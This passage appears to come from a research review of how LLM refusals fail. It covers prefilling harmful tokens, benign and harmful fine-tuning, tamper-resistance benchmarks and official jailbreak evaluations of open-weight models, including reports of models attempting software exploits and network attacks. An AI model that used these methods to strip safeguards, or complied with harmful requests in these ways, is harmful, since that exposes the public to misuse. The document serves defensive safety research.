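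If this is right, anything that gets a model past its usual opening should defeat its safety training. Llama 2-Chat 7B normally refused all the requests, but it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when its answer already began with five harmful tokens, and 57.0% of the time when it began with 40.

The first proposed remedy is to train on "recovery" examples, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time the answer refused from the start, and otherwise the refusal came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They also included the model's own answers to ordinary requests to preserve its helpfulness.

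| Attack | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for adversarial text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Different sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new model improved most against the first two attacks, which closely resemble its new training data. The automated search still worked, but half as often as before, so a shallow opening can't be the only weakness. The AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model's safety held up better under fine-tuning on ordinary data, but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

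### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Many people fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes, such as answering customers' questions. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned models on two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and tested them on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers on a five-point scale, and only the worst grade counted as harmful.

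| Training data | Llama 2-Chat 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples raised the rate far more, to about 80% for Llama 2-Chat and 90% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing in safety examples helped only partly. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca with 500 safety examples added, its rate was 19.7%, still well above its initial rate.

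The largest recent study of fine-tuning on harmless data is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight assistants with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

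The effect of fine-tuning on safety depended heavily on the kind of data. With LoRA, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, while Dolly did so in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly did no harm. The exception was Olmo 2 13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Results also varied by chance, with repeated runs of the same model on the same data differing by up to 26 points.

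*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports substantial safety losses after training on GSM8K, including in Llama 3.1 8B, which kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiment. Training on a narrow dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stays safe, and developers need to test each fine-tuned model.

Cao and colleagues also asked whether these models had forgotten which requests are harmful. They trained a simple linear classifier on each original model's internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. To measure how well it separated the two, they used

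$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \mu_{\mathrm{harmless}}}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the average classifier score for each group and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept 97% to 113% of the original separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The change came later, at the last token before the answer begins. Models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the separation there, compared with 87% for the others. Models whose compliance had risen more kept less of the separation.

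So the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Fine-tuning seems to weaken the step that turns this distinction into a refusal when the model chooses its first word. This fits the idea of shallow alignment and may explain why broad instruction data do the most damage, since they teach a model to start helping immediately with all kinds of requests. However, finding this information with a classifier doesn't show that the model uses it.

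### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, a developer can protect those tokens while training the rest of the answer normally. This is the second remedy in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual SFT loss with

$$-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t\,\ell_t), \qquad \ell_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

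where $\ell_t$ measures how much more probable training has made token $t$ than it was in the original assistant. Each token's effect on the weights is multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t\ell_t)$, which equals 1 at the start of training. The researchers set $\beta_t$ at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is about seven times as probable as before ($\ell_t = 2$), the multiplier is 0.04 for the second token but 0.90 for the tenth. The opening of the answer soon stops changing, while the rest keeps learning.

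Llama 2-Chat fine-tuned on harmful examples with this loss had an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary SFT. When the model was fine-tuned on a harmless task, summarising conversations, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, with almost no loss of quality. Accuracy on GSM8K was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary SFT.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words instead of positions. They score each token $v$ in the vocabulary by

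$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\mathrm{safe}}(v) - p_{\mathrm{base}}(v)\big]$$

which is how much more probability the safety-trained model gives it than the base model does, averaged over responses to harmful requests. The top scorers include "I", "cannot" and "provide". Their method, PACT, penalises the model during fine-tuning if its probabilities for the top 50 tokens move away from the original assistant's.

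Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on two tasks, including sorting AG News articles by topic, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The table shows accuracy on each task and attack success on HarmBench.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Attack success | AG News accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 7.0% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 81.7% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
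| Protecting the first tokens | 56.0% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 45.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Protecting the first tokens worked much less well here than on Llama 2-Chat. PACT did better on both tasks but still left the model less safe than before fine-tuning. Without the harmful examples, ordinary SFT on AG News raised attack success to only 8.0%.

PACT uses the original assistant as its reference, but that assistant may itself become less likely to refuse when it is given a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer. PACT therefore also uses the assistant's predictions without the request. This addition accounted for most of PACT's gain on AG News, lowering the attack success rate from 51.5% to 10.5%. A final adjustment raised the rate to the 13.5% in the table. Wang and colleagues measured only task accuracy and attack success, so the model might also refuse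 more harmless requests.

Both methods work only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use them. They can help a careful developer or a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but someone who wants to remove an open model's safeguards can use ordinary training instead.

### Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

Tamper-resistant training, done before a model is released, is meant to make its safeguards hard to remove. One method, TAR, simulates removal attempts during training so that the model learns to resist them.

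In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because a model that has lost its abilities is less dangerous. Every model scored above 0.74 on harmful requests under at least one attack.

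TAR lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving ability. Some helped against a much weaker attack. After tuning, one defence cut Qwen3 8B's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same model scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength version of the attack.

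Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. Retraining can then restore the model's willingness to answer, but not knowledge it never had. This should work best for specialised knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. It offers little protection against scam messages or hateful text, which any fluent model can write. A determined user could also supply the missing material. Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that filtering would be expensive and that models might still generalise to harmful behaviour from the remaining data. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences based on refusal, so their results don't show how well filtering works.

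According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers have begun to use such techniques. OpenAI used some of them for its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its "high" capability thresholds. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the gpt-oss models are the only frontier open-weight models whose developer is known to have reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The safety report still describes the real-world effectiveness of these safeguards as uncertain.

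### Official evaluations of open-weight models

Government institutes have mostly tested open-weight models with prompts alone. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks, and the American models with 5% to 12%. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* gives similar figures of 94% and 8%. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so open-weight models aren't necessarily easy to jailbreak. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, found weaknesses in all eight open-weight models it tested.

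CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks was used. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required developing working exploits for software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it was compared with, though less often than other Chinese models.

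CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the closed models with their providers' filters switched on. As in Latif and colleagues' tests, those filters may explain some of the gap between the open and closed models. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since users who host the model themselves can remove its refusals.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

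### AI feedback and human feedback

Models trained on human feedback share these weaknesses. In both papers, Qi and colleagues found fragile refusals in Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained on human comparisons. The explanation for shallow alignment also applies whether people or models label the answers. If every answer to a harmful request opens with a refusal, the labeler never judges what would have followed a harmful opening.

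Models trained with AI feedback show signs of the same fragility. In Cao and colleagues' study, Olmo 2, whose preference data came from an AI judge, lost refusals in 10 of its 15 fine-tuned versions, and Llama 3.1 8B lost them in 9 of 15. The two models differ in far more than their feedback, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of AI labels. In *TamperBench*, all the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence had average scores between 0.82 and 0.85 under malicious attacks, despite large differences in their original safety training.

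The gap is larger for jailbreaks. Zephyr and Starling did far worse than Llama 2-Chat, but they had received little or no safety training. In the WildJailbreak experiment, prompts and refusals written by models worked much better than older public data that included human preferences. The researchers suspect that the human-preferred answers were poor examples to imitate because people had only judged them better than an alternative. So what the data cover and how developers use them seem to matter more than who provides the labels.

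None of these studies changes only the source of the feedback and then tests the models with jailbreaks or further fine-tuning. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* made a controlled comparison, but with closed models and without either test. Saha and colleagues compared automatic and human labels on open models, but the two versions also learned from different prompts and answers. To settle the question, researchers could have people and a model label the same pairs, train one copy of an open SFT model on each set of labels, and test both copies with the same jailbreaks and further fine-tuning.
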